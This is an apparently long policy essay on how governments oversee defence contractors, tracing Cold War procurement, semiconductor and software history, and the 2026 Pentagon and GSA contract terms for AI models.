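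An inspector on site could still notice a hazard that no cost report would show, but only inspectors who wanted to find problems would be effective. The historian Paul Edwards, whom Volmar quotes, concluded that the people testing SAGE under combat conditions had fudged the results to hide its flaws. The Air Force was testing a system it had championed, and oversight by any customer committed to the product has the same weakness.

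A firm that wanted classified work needed a facility clearance, which required it to show the government who owned and ran it and to follow rules for guarding secrets. Its staff needed personal clearances. These clearances were the most direct form of risk oversight in defence contracting, because they dealt with spies, theft and foreign control regardless of the weapon's price. But they also narrowed the government's choice of suppliers, because newcomers without clearance could not see the work they might bid for.

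**Technical data rights.** A government that owns a weapon may still lack the right to use the drawings needed to repair it. Who gets that right usually depends on who paid for the development, and the two sides can disagree about who paid. In a discussion featured on a podcast produced by Lofgren, Shay Assad, a former Pentagon pricing chief, argued that defence firms take less risk than commercial ones because the government reimburses their independent research, and that this should affect both prices and intellectual property. Kelly Kyes replied that firms need the reimbursement because such research has no commercial use. Assad's case is stronger where the firm can then charge the government for exclusive access to the results.

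Nearly every government contract included a changes clause that let officials order alterations within the contract's scope. The contractor had to comply but was compensated. Officials could also terminate a contract for the government's convenience, even if the contractor was not at fault, without paying the profits it had expected to make. Commercial customers rarely have either right. The Air Force used these rights to shrink SAGE several times, and in 1959 it suspended a plan for underground centres after digging had begun at only one site.

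Letting too many people change a design can do harm. In the 1950s the Air Force's missile managers bypassed normal procedures to work faster, which removed some necessary checks. The foreword to *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (Johnson, 2002) links this to a series of failed test flights and cost overruns. The Air Force responded with configuration control, which required engineers to get recorded approval before altering a design. Officials could then see who had changed what, which helped them manage cost and danger.

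This supervision was expensive. The trade association, which had an interest in stressing the burden, cites an estimate that management systems and reports consumed about ten percent of procurement spending. A contractor could pass much of that cost on to the government, which had asked for the paperwork, but the association points out that commercial customers would not pay for it.

### One buyer facing one seller

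A government can be the only buyer of a weapon and still have only one firm to buy it from. Economists call this bilateral monopoly, and they cannot predict from theory alone which side will do better. Eric Lofgren, who runs the website Acquisition Talk, argues that the Pentagon lost its advantage by looking for a single best system to perform several missions. It therefore held fewer competitions, and once it had chosen a winner, it had no parallel project to fall back on and could need the programme to succeed more than the company did.

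In 1948 an aviation executive wrote to the Air Force secretary that the country could not do without the aircraft industry but could do without any particular firm. Lofgren argues that the second claim stopped being true. A government can also lose its alternatives within a single project. After the Air Force dropped the Michigan design in 1953, SAGE was the only system of its kind it had in development.

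The trade association argued the opposite in 1973, saying that true bilateral monopoly was rare because the government could commission another design, find a second manufacturer or meet the need in a different way. If only one yard built a certain cargo ship, for example, the military could send its supplies by air. The association conceded that some of these alternatives take time. An official negotiating next year's price gains little leverage from a second manufacturer that would need ten years to start production.

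Its own account of bidding also supports Lofgren. Before an award, officials could push rival firms to cut their prices over several rounds of negotiation. Some firms responded by "buying in", or knowingly bidding below cost, hoping to recover the loss later through design changes and follow-on orders. This makes sense only if a contractor expects its position to improve once its rivals have gone. The government had the most leverage before it signed, so that was the time to secure inspection rights, data rights and a price for later orders.

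In theory, a monopsony gets low prices by buying less, but a sole buyer may also be unable to cut its purchases. David Day, an Air Force lieutenant quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Does the DOD have monopsony power in defense markets?* (2019), argued that foreign threats and politics largely determine how much the Pentagon buys. In the mid-1950s, the Air Force could hardly have justified to Congress leaving half the country undefended until IBM lowered its price. Day added that contractors who team up on a project can hide what each of them spends.

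#### What auditors cannot see

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained why even perfect audits leave a buyer at a disadvantage. An auditor can verify that a contractor spent $90 million but can't tell whether the contractor is an inefficient firm that worked hard or an efficient one that made little effort.

Suppose the government must have a system that would cost either 80 or 100 to build, with equal odds, and only the contractor knows which. The firm could cut its cost by 10 by managing the work strictly, but it would need 4 to make up for the extra trouble. Under a fixed price the firm keeps what it saves, so it makes the effort. The price has to be at least 94, or a firm with high costs would refuse the job (100 − 10 + 4 = 94). A firm with low costs would accept 74, so at a price of 94 it gets 20 more than it needs.

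If the government reimburses costs instead, the firm has no reason to make the effort. The government pays 80 or 100, an average of 90, which is 4 less than the fixed price even though the work is wasteful. A fixed price can be cheaper when costs are less uncertain. If the possible costs were 85 and 95, a fixed price of 89 would be enough, which is less than the average reimbursement of 90.

Laffont and Tirole showed that a buyer can do better by offering a choice between a fixed price and a contract that shares the costs, since efficient firms tend to choose the fixed price. The efficient firm still keeps some extra profit, even when the buyer is its only customer, because it knows more about its own work than the buyer does.

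The economist William Rogerson gave a reason why a government might accept some weakness in price negotiations. Officials cannot easily write a contract for a good idea that nobody has had yet, but they can let the firm with the best design earn a healthy profit on production. That prize encourages others to invest in research. On this view, part of the apparent weakness is the cost of getting new technology.

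#### The mergers of the 1990s

In 1993 Defence Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the leaders of the defence industry to a dinner later known as the "Last Supper". Perry showed them that the shrinking budget could not support so many companies and encouraged them to merge. The Pentagon would not direct the mergers, but it offered to reimburse some of the restructuring costs. By one count on Acquisition Talk, the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors has since fallen from 51 to five.

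Mullins (2025), in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, argues that falling budgets, foreign competition and financial pressure would have led the firms to merge even without the dinner, which is often blamed for the whole change. More industries had also become exposed to defence cuts during the build-up of the early 1980s. Of 537 industries that the Bureau of Labor Statistics studied, 21 sold at least a tenth of their output to defence, directly or indirectly, in 1977, and 45 did so in 1985. Mullins accepts that the Pentagon's encouragement may have sped up the mergers and prevented some needed antitrust scrutiny. A sole buyer that cuts its orders will probably lose suppliers whether or not it encourages them to merge, but it does not have to help pay for the mergers.

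*The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement*, by Carril and Duggan (2020), measured the effects using Pentagon contracts from 1985 to 2001. The five largest contractors' share of contract spending rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000. That share covers everything the Pentagon buys, including office supplies, so it understates the concentration in weapons. Carril and Duggan compared markets that the mergers affected heavily with markets they barely affected. They estimated that a merger between two firms that each held 10 percent of a market would raise the share of money awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by 7 percentage points, and the share going to cost-plus contracts by 5 points.

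Carril and Duggan found no significant increase in what the government paid after the mergers, either across product markets or on major weapon programmes. They concluded that its power as a buyer had restrained the merged firms, which would have to come back for the next contract. Their study is the best evidence against the claim that monopsony power had become an illusion. But they inferred this explanation from the absence of a price rise, and savings from combining factories could have produced the same result. Their data also end only four years after the 1997 mergers, too soon to show what the merged firms would charge over the life of later weapons.

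#### The F-35 and TransDigm

A buyer's early choices affect how much control it has over maintenance. When the Pentagon launched the F-35 fighter, it did not secure all the technical data it would need to maintain the aircraft itself or bring in competing repair firms. Government auditors have repeatedly criticised the resulting dependence on Lockheed Martin. The company also depends on the F-35, which accounts for 26 percent of its annual sales, according to Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. But it can be confident of that income because the armed forces cannot quickly replace a fighter they have built their plans around.

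The spare parts company TransDigm exposed a gap in the pricing rules. It was the only supplier of many of the aircraft parts it sold, and the Pentagon's inspector general found that it had earned excessive profits on most of the parts examined. Many of the orders were too small for the law to require certified cost data. Contracting officers could still ask for cost information, but the company often refused, and the military needed the parts.

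The F-35 and TransDigm cases have different remedies. At the start of the F-35 program, while it still had competing bidders, the government should have bought the right it later lacked, and better audits would have done little to make up for that. With TransDigm, officials lacked the cost data to challenge a price. Congress could extend the disclosure rules to smaller orders, though the government would still have only one supplier.

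### What the government kept when it overpaid

A buyer can pay too much for a technology and still control it. SAGE ran far over budget, yet the Air Force decided how many centres to build, and the government began closing them when the main Soviet threat shifted from bombers to missiles. None of the companies involved could have kept the network running for other customers. The government is in a weak position on F-35 maintenance, but it still has inspectors on the production line and still controls who may see the plane's secrets.

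Inspection and clearances remain more effective than price controls when competition disappears. An auditor needs other firms' prices to judge whether a price is fair, but an inspector can check a weld, or a security officer a locked room, without comparing firms. The contractor also has little reason to shut these officials out, since it has no other customer that would let it work without them.

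A sole buyer's power to end the work is less secure. The Air Force could cut SAGE because it no longer needed so much of it. It is much harder to cancel something that the government badly needs and only one company makes, as the administration found with its SpaceX contracts. The government kept some power over the structure of the industry. In 1998, the Justice Department, with the Pentagon's support, blocked Lockheed Martin's proposed merger with Northrop Grumman.

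All these rights also depend on people who can use them. Mullins argues that the government has stripped away much of its own ability to manage procurement, and treats this as a deeper problem than the 1993 dinner. A contractual right to see every drawing in a factory achieves little if nobody on the government's side can read the drawings. The Air Force had the Lincoln Laboratory for SAGE, but few later programmes had an independent designer as good.

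The government's leverage over Cold War contractors therefore differs least from its leverage over AI firms on price. Cold War officials could inspect contractors' books and disallow expenses, but they still paid for enormous overruns. If several companies offer similar AI models, a government buying one at a commercial price may get better value than it would from a contractor with no rivals.

The contrast in company size is also weaker than it looks. IBM was a mainly commercial company, but it accepted the Air Force's terms because the Air Force was paying for a separate product and for research that IBM badly wanted to do. The AI developers have found other funders for their research.

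The contrast between a sole buyer and a minor customer still holds for inspection, expertise and the power to stop work. Cold War officials could enter the plant because they were paying for the work inside it, and often the government owned the building. They also employed designers who knew the technology. When they ended a project, usually no one else continued it, whereas an AI developer that loses a government contract goes on training and selling its models.

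A government could try to recreate the old arrangement by ordering its own version of a model, with its own inspectors and cleared staff. IBM sold the SAGE computer to nobody else, so inspecting that machine meant inspecting the whole product. A military version of a commercial model shares most of its development with the commercial version, so inspectors who could examine only the military version would miss much of what determines whether it is safe.

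## How governments lost their place as main customer for chips and software

In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American firms sold. By 1968 it was spending almost 30 times as much on them, but its share of the market had fallen to 37 percent. An official who looked only at the budget would have missed this decline. The history of chips, the programming language Ada and the Clipper encryption chip shows how to notice such a decline and why officials found it so hard to reverse.

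### The first integrated circuits

An integrated circuit combines transistors and other electronic parts on one piece of material. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first in 1958. The armed forces wanted them because a system wired from thousands of separate parts had thousands of connections that could fail. Kreps (2026), in *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership*, describes two equivalent computers that Texas Instruments built with Air Force sponsorship. One needed 9,000 separate components and the other 587 integrated circuits.

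Commercial buyers were more cautious than the government about integrated circuits. IBM, the largest private customer of every major chipmaker in 1960, decided against using them in its System/360 computers. In *Anteing Up*, Slomovic (1988) credits two government decisions with starting large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile.

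The economist John Tilton published the standard figures for these years in 1971:

| Year | US sales ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Government share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | $3.32 |
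| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | $2.33 |

The government shares for the first three years are Tilton's estimates. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) reproduces another series, in which the government's share in 1965 is 55 percent instead of 72. The two series have the same total for that year and the same direction of change.

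Prices fell because manufacturers learned from experience. Tilton found that the cost of making these early devices fell by 20 to 30 percent each time cumulative output doubled. Dividing sales by average price suggests that firms made about 80,000 circuits in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Cumulative output therefore doubled more than 11 times, and the average price fell by about 23 percent with each doubling, within Tilton's range for costs.

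At $50 each, integrated circuits made sense mainly for missiles and spacecraft, where weight and reliability mattered more than money. By the time the price had fallen to $8, computer makers were buying them in quantity. In the series that Mowery uses, computer makers accounted for 35 percent of sales in 1965. Their orders pushed costs down further, which attracted makers of industrial equipment and consumer goods. Manufacturers could also plan for future price cuts, since *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (Electronics World, 1965) projected that the average price would fall to $1 by 1970. Once commercial orders were large enough to keep costs falling, the industry no longer needed government orders.

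The government helped bring about its own decline as the main customer. It paid high prices for the first units and gave contracts to young companies. It also required chipmakers to share designs and know-how with a second producer in case a supplier failed to deliver. This requirement created a competitive industry that could serve other customers.

The government's share of the market fell to 20 percent in 1974 and 10 percent in 1978, and military demand was below 10 percent by the 1990s. Around 2020, government buyers accounted for about 1 percent of worldwide chip sales, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Spending was a poor measure of the government's place in the market, because its purchases of all semiconductor devices, including single transistors, doubled from $258 million in 1960 to $536 million in 1977 while their share of shipments fell from 48 percent to 12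 percent.

### VHSIC and the Trusted Foundry

By the 1970s, military chips often lagged behind commercial ones. The armed forces wanted parts that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, passed special reliability tests and stayed in production for a weapon's whole life. Their orders were also hard to predict. Slomovic reports that commercial firms became increasingly unwilling to take on military work when they had much larger markets elsewhere.

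The Pentagon responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, or VHSIC, which paid contractors to develop military chips far better than any then in the laboratory. The Pentagon planned to spend a little over $200 million in six years, but the programme lasted ten and cost nearly $900 million. That averaged only about $90 million a year, or 2 percent of the American semiconductor industry's shipments in 1977.

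Intel and Advanced Micro Devices refused to join the Pentagon's Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme, citing possible security restrictions. The Pentagon limited exports, publication and commercial use to keep the technology from the Soviet Union. The firms that did join had invested about $300 million of their own money, probably in the hope of selling to civilian customers. They wanted to use the results commercially and keep them from rivals, but the Pentagon wanted to share them among defence contractors. IBM combined its VHSIC work with proprietary technology that the Pentagon could not force it to share.

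Judgements of the VHSIC programme differ. Slomovic, writing while it was under way, found that it had met the technical goals of its first phase. But only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving circuit cards with the new chips, because managers of other weapons were reluctant to risk expensive, untried parts. Mowery concludes that VHSIC failed to meet its objectives. Blessing (2025), in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, also finds no major advances, but credits the programme with turning chipmakers towards long-term research. The programme could pay for good chips, but it could not make the leading firms work on military terms. Intel, for example, was preparing a commercial processor with more than a million transistors without having taken any VHSIC money.

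In 1987 the government tried to support the commercial industry directly by helping to fund SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers that worked to improve manufacturing in the face of Japanese competition. In 1994 SEMATECH's board decided to stop taking federal money after fiscal year 1996.

The Pentagon and the National Security Agency began the Trusted Foundry programme in 2004 to get advanced chips from a factory where nobody could tamper with the product or steal a secret design. IBM was the only US-based company that could meet this need. Officials checked the people and processes involved, and suppliers that joined later had to obtain facility clearances. Although the government was a minor customer, it gained real oversight of risks inside a commercial business by paying for it and making demands only about its own chips.

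The arrangement was weak because IBM could leave it. Mak (2015), in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, testified for Congress's audit office that the Pentagon's strategy covered tampering and leaks but not the danger of relying on a single source. By August 2014 the Pentagon had accredited 64 suppliers, but only IBM offered the leading-edge technology it needed. Two months later IBM announced that it would hand its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company whose main investor belonged to the government of the United Arab Emirates. The sale needed approval under the rules on foreign investment, so the government could have blocked it, but that would not have made IBM want to stay in the business.

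US officials approved the sale, and the Pentagon moved its contract to GlobalFoundries. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing chips with features below 12 nanometres, and the programme could no longer guarantee access to the most advanced ones. According to Blessing, the Pentagon did not expect the decision. The department has since signed a ten-year contract with GlobalFoundries for chips of 12 nanometres and larger, and used $3 billion in public subsidies to have Intel make advanced chips in a secure facility. Blessing warns that the department is unprepared for decisions Intel may make for commercial reasons.

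Leading chip firms no longer seek the Pentagon's business and sometimes avoid it, according to *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), a report by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. A state-of-the-art factory costs tens of billions of dollars, too much for a customer with small and varied orders. The committee therefore advised the Pentagon to become a "fast follower", the first military in the world to adopt each new commercial technology. This would give the armed forces better chips but little say over how firms design them.

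### Ada

The Pentagon also tried to standardise its software. In the early 1970s its programmers and contractors were using more than 450 programming languages and dialects, so code written for one weapon was hard to reuse in another and few people could maintain it. The department held an international design competition, which a team at the French company CII Honeywell Bull won in 1979 with a language called Ada. Its designers made it strict so that it would expose many mistakes before a program ran in an aircraft or missile.

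The Pentagon opened an Ada office in December 1980 and required the language for new software from 1987. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) notes that officials also saw the rule as a way to make the department's own programmes adopt modern engineering methods. In 1990 Congress also legally required Ada wherever it was cost-effective.

Outside defence, most companies chose other languages over Ada, particularly C and C++. A language becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because toolmakers write for the largest group of users and programmers learn what most employers want. Rapid growth in commercial software therefore strengthened Ada's rivals, much as commercial orders had lowered the price of chips. The Pentagon could pay for Ada tools and training, but it could not make a bank or a maker of office software choose the language. Contractors that followed the Pentagon's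 Ada rule had to work with fewer tools and a smaller pool of programmers.

Officials enforced the Ada mandate inconsistently even inside the Pentagon, according to the announcement of the council's study in Software Engineering News. The council recommended keeping the requirement for warfighting software and dropping it for military applications that resembled commercial ones, according to Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996). Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary who had asked for the study, went further and ended the mandate altogether on April 29, 1997, with the memorandum *Use of the Ada Programming Language*. A year later the department announced that it would close the Ada office, which cost about $4 million a year, as Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998) reported.

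A government standard is more likely to last when other buyers have the same problem. Ada, the Pentagon's standard programming language, survived in safety-critical work such as aviation, where some civilian customers also worried about software errors. Most software companies in the 1990s cared more about speed and cost.

### The Clipper chip

With Ada, the Pentagon was mainly setting rules for its own suppliers, but with the Clipper chip, the Clinton administration tried to use federal purchases to change what everyone else bought. In 1992 AT&T developed a device that encrypted telephone calls, and law enforcement officials feared that it would make wiretaps useless. The administration responded in April 1993 by announcing Clipper, which encrypted calls strongly but gave the government a way to decrypt them.

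Each Clipper chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. During a call, the chip also transmitted the key for that conversation, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves, recover the conversation's key and decrypt the call.

The administration made the scheme voluntary and relied on two incentives. The first was a large government order. A federal briefing from February 1993, published by the privacy group EPIC (1993), planned for AT&T to produce 9,000 devices by April for about $9 million. Each would cost about $1,000, roughly half what the FBI was paying for an older type of secure telephone equipment. The second was easier export. The government restricted sales of strong encryption abroad but offered more lenient treatment to products that used its key system.

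9,000 was the planned number of devices, and AT&T may have delivered a different number. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, recalls in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the government agreed to buy "a significant quantity" and became the only major customer. Most of the units it bought stayed unopened in storage for more than ten years. According to the Crypto Museum, AT&T's device was the only telephone encryptor built around the Clipper chip.

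Other customers had little reason to want key escrow. Blaze lists the objections of the time in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. The scheme required expensive hardware just as ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt with software. The National Security Agency had designed the cipher in secret, so outsiders could not check it. Criminals could avoid any product that the government had promised to be able to decrypt. Foreign buyers had even less reason to give the keys to Washington, which weakened the export incentive. Programmers responded by releasing strong encryption software to the public, so people who wanted privacy had an alternative.

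In 1994 Blaze also showed that the chip could fail at its main purpose, because a user could keep the strong encryption while leaving investigators nothing they could unlock. A receiving chip checked the block of data with a code of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until it accepted a false one.

Government orders had worked for integrated circuits because other customers wanted the same product at a lower price. A bigger order might have made Clipper cheaper, but most private customers did not want its distinguishing feature, the government's keys, at any price.

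### The reforms of 1994

While Clipper was failing, the Pentagon was changing how it bought most products. It had tens of thousands of military specifications and standards, which told suppliers in detail how to make and test a product. These controlled quality, but a commercial firm often had to run a separate production line to meet them. Many firms decided the business was not worth it, which left the military with fewer suppliers and older technology.

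In a memorandum signed on June 29, 1994, *Specifications & Standards: A New Way of Doing Business*, Defence Secretary William Perry told the armed services to describe the performance they needed and let suppliers decide how to achieve it. Where that was impractical, they were to use commercial standards. Officials would generally need a waiver to impose a military specification, whereas previously they had needed to justify departing from one.

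Congress made a similar change in the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which President Clinton signed that October. The act set out the preference for commercial products that agencies still follow, and exempted these purchases from many laws that applied to other contracts. Its definition of commercial products included some that firms had modified for the government or had not yet sold to the public. A second law in 1996 widened the exemptions.

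Agencies that bought on commercial terms gave up several tools they had used on Cold War contractors, including certified cost data, cost accounting standards and, in most cases, their own inspections during production. They also had a weaker claim to technical data, because the law presumed that the supplier had developed the product with its own money. They could no longer order changes, because the standard commercial contract required both sides to agree to them.

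The government kept its right to end a contract for its own convenience, and firms still needed clearances for classified work. This was a reasonable exchange for ordinary goods, because competition does more than an audit to keep down the price of a laptop, and the government has little need to inspect the factory. It is less reasonable for a product with few civilian buyers. In the 1990s the Air Force bought the C-130J military transport plane as a commercial item, although nearly all the plane's customers were armed forces, and then lacked the cost data to judge the price. The Air Force moved to a traditional contract in 2006.

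Governments adopted the reforms because they had lost leverage in fields such as electronics, where commercial firms already had better products. Agencies now buy much of their AI on the same terms, although some of the tools they gave up would help them oversee its risks.

### Recognising the decline early

Several of the warnings in these cases are measurable, and some came long before officials acted on them.

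| Sign | Where it appeared | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spending rises while market share falls | Integrated circuits from 1962 | The government's share of sales each year |
| Only the government wants a costly feature | Military chips, Clipper | Whether any private customer would pay for it |
| The government's version is older than the commercial one | Military chips in the 1970s | Months between commercial release and government use |
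| Leading firms refuse the work | VHSIC | Which capable firms did not bid, and why |
| Officials keep excusing contractors from their own rule | Trusted Foundry | The number of waivers and the reasons for them |
| A supplier's business decision surprises the government | IBM in 2014, GlobalFoundries in 2018 | How much notice the contract requires |

The government was buying less than half of all integrated circuits by 1967, but it did not start its Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) program until about 1980. By then the most capable firms had enough other business to turn the government down. An official who wants inspection rights or guaranteed supply should ask for them while the government's share of the market is still high, even if they don't seem urgent.

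The age of the technology a government uses is often easier to observe than the government's share of the market. In Conversations with Tyler's *Christopher Kirchhoff on Military Innovation and the Future of War* (2024), Kirchhoff, who helped found the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, compared the F-35 fighter with the iPhone. The Pentagon froze the fighter's design in 2001 and the aircraft became operational in 2016, while Apple changes the iPhone's processor every year. A customer that takes 15 years to field a product has little influence on an industry that replaces its designs every year.

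Unlike in all these cases, the government was never the main customer for AI at scale. AI developers never went through a period like 1962, when a chipmaker that refused the government's terms had nobody else to sell to. Officials have no old inspection rights to preserve, and they can't use a falling market share as a sign that they are losing leverage, because the government's share was tiny from the start.

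An agency can still track the other signs, such as how far its approved models lag behind the public ones and whether a developer can withdraw a model at short notice. AI looks better than chips on one of these signs, the willingness of leading firms to work with the military. Leading chipmakers avoid the Pentagon, but four of the main AI developers accepted awards from it in 2025. The military also uses broadly the same models as businesses do, so it benefits from commercial improvements without paying for a separate product, much as the National Academies recommended for chips.

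Buying a larger share of the market would be very expensive. The government still accounted for 37 percent of the integrated circuit market in 1968, when its share was already falling. The same share of OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2025 would have been more than $7 billion, about 37 times the ceiling of the company's Pentagon award that year. The Commerce Department did not have to buy anything to place restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

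## Writing contract terms as a minor customer

An agency that provides a tiny part of an AI firm's revenue can still negotiate its contract. What it gets depends on five choices: the form of the contract, whether to buy from the developer or through a prime contractor, whose licence terms apply, who interprets them, and what the remedy is for a breach. Public argument in 2026 was mostly about the licence terms, but the other choices determine whether anyone can enforce them.

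### The contract form and the seller

An agency that wants unusual rights has a better chance of getting them through an other transaction agreement, which the two sides draft from scratch, than through a commercial purchase, which starts from the vendor's terms. The type of agreement also affects disputes. As Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), a firm with a standard contract must usually keep working while it pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, and if it wins it usually gets money. The act does not cover other transaction agreements, so the two sides have only the procedures and remedies they wrote in. If the agency wants the vendor to keep the service running during a dispute, or the vendor wants a quick ruling on a forbidden use, they have to negotiate those terms.

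When OpenAI announced its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, it did not say what kind of agreement it was. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit, shows that the two sides amended their 2025 prototype agreement. The 2025 agreement was an other transaction agreement, so OpenAI's remedies depend on dispute terms that neither side has published.

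Buying through a prime contractor can be quicker, because the contractor already has a platform on classified networks and takes responsibility for making the model work there. But the developer's restrictions may then be in a separate contract between the two companies, with different rights and remedies. The agency also learns less about the model. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes advice to the department's buyers that more information is generally available "from sources closer to the original LLM developer". An agency that wants test results or warnings about changes to a model should either contract with the developer or require the prime contractor to get the developer's agreement to provide them.

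### Whose licence terms apply

On January 9, 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. His memorandum (Department of War, 2026) also directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical barriers as well as contract terms. On that reading, the department does not want a model that refuses a lawful request because of its maker's safety policy.

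A less noticed part of the memorandum may increase the Pentagon's leverage more, because it would make suppliers easier to replace. Hegseth ordered programme managers to require modular designs, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to replace a component without the prime contractor's help.

The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed similar use rights for civilian agencies in March. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The vendor would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights, so the rule seems to have been aimed more at filters around the model than at refusals the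 model had learned.

Industry objected, and GSA withdrew both provisions in June, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new draft limited the licence to the work defined in each contract and to features the vendor already sold commercially.

GSA issued a final version as a class deviation at the end of September, effective October 19. A class deviation is an authorised departure from the agency's regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the changes since June and does not report that the broad licence returned. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, the clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, including those a user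 accepts by clicking, and GSA planned to add it to its schedule contracts in November. A vendor's use policy should therefore still apply where it does not conflict with the clause.

The Pentagon got several leading firms to accept terms allowing any lawful use, while GSA had to back down. GSA's clause would have covered every vendor selling AI capabilities through its contracts, and many of those vendors were resellers with no power to change a developer's policy. The Pentagon was negotiating with a few companies that wanted classified work, and it had just excluded Anthropic for refusing such terms.

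### What OpenAI, Google and others agreed

OpenAI signed its amended agreement on February 27, within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and published extracts the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

The contract wording was narrower than the red lines. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the constitutional, statutory and Pentagon rules it named. It barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the department loosened its policy, the restriction could therefore loosen too. OpenAI denies this and says the contract refers to the surveillance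 and weapons rules as they stood at signing. Tillipman found limited support for that in the published text. The text cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, but OpenAI has not published any wording that ties the contract to the other rules as they stood at signing.

After a backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment on March 2 and published the new wording. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon accepted that the ban covers deliberate tracking with commercially purchased personal data. Defence intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The two sides had not formally signed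 the revision by the morning of March 3, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). By September, OpenAI was describing its red lines as part of a signed agreement.

Outsiders can check little of this. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the February 27 amendment. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes another document, which defined OpenAI's national security models as having "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then retracted the confirmation. OpenAI says the phrase came from a Pentagon draft and that the department removed it when the company objected. If that is right, a vendor could still reject an important term after Hegseth's memorandum.

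Google reached its own classified agreement in late April. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that it allows use for "any lawful government purpose" and gives the company no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that the parties also agreed that Google does not intend the system for, and the Pentagon should not use it for, mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The oversight condition might apply only to weapons, or it might also allow mass surveillance under human supervision.

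OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety mechanisms, but Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

On May 1 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with SpaceX (which had acquired xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined a few hours later, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* describes the common purpose as "lawful operational use". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had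 accepted terms similar to Google's. Similar terms can leave vendors with very different amounts of control, as the difference over safety settings shows.

### One surveillance project under three wordings

Suppose a military office that protects bases buys phone location records from a data broker. It wants a model to combine the records with public social media posts and identify people who often come near the bases, most of them Americans. Fortune (2026) reported that experts have long warned about what advanced AI can do with scattered data that seem harmless on their own. The office's lawyers conclude that the project is legal because anyone could buy the records.

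If the contract explicitly bans mass domestic surveillance, the office must also decide whether the project counts as mass surveillance, and the vendor can disagree. Anthropic reportedly wanted a ban of this kind and the power to enforce it. A vendor could refuse to support the project if it sees the request before work starts, or claim a breach if it learns of the project later. The two sides would probably argue about what "mass" means, since it is unclear whether tracking 500 people qualifies if the contract sets no number.

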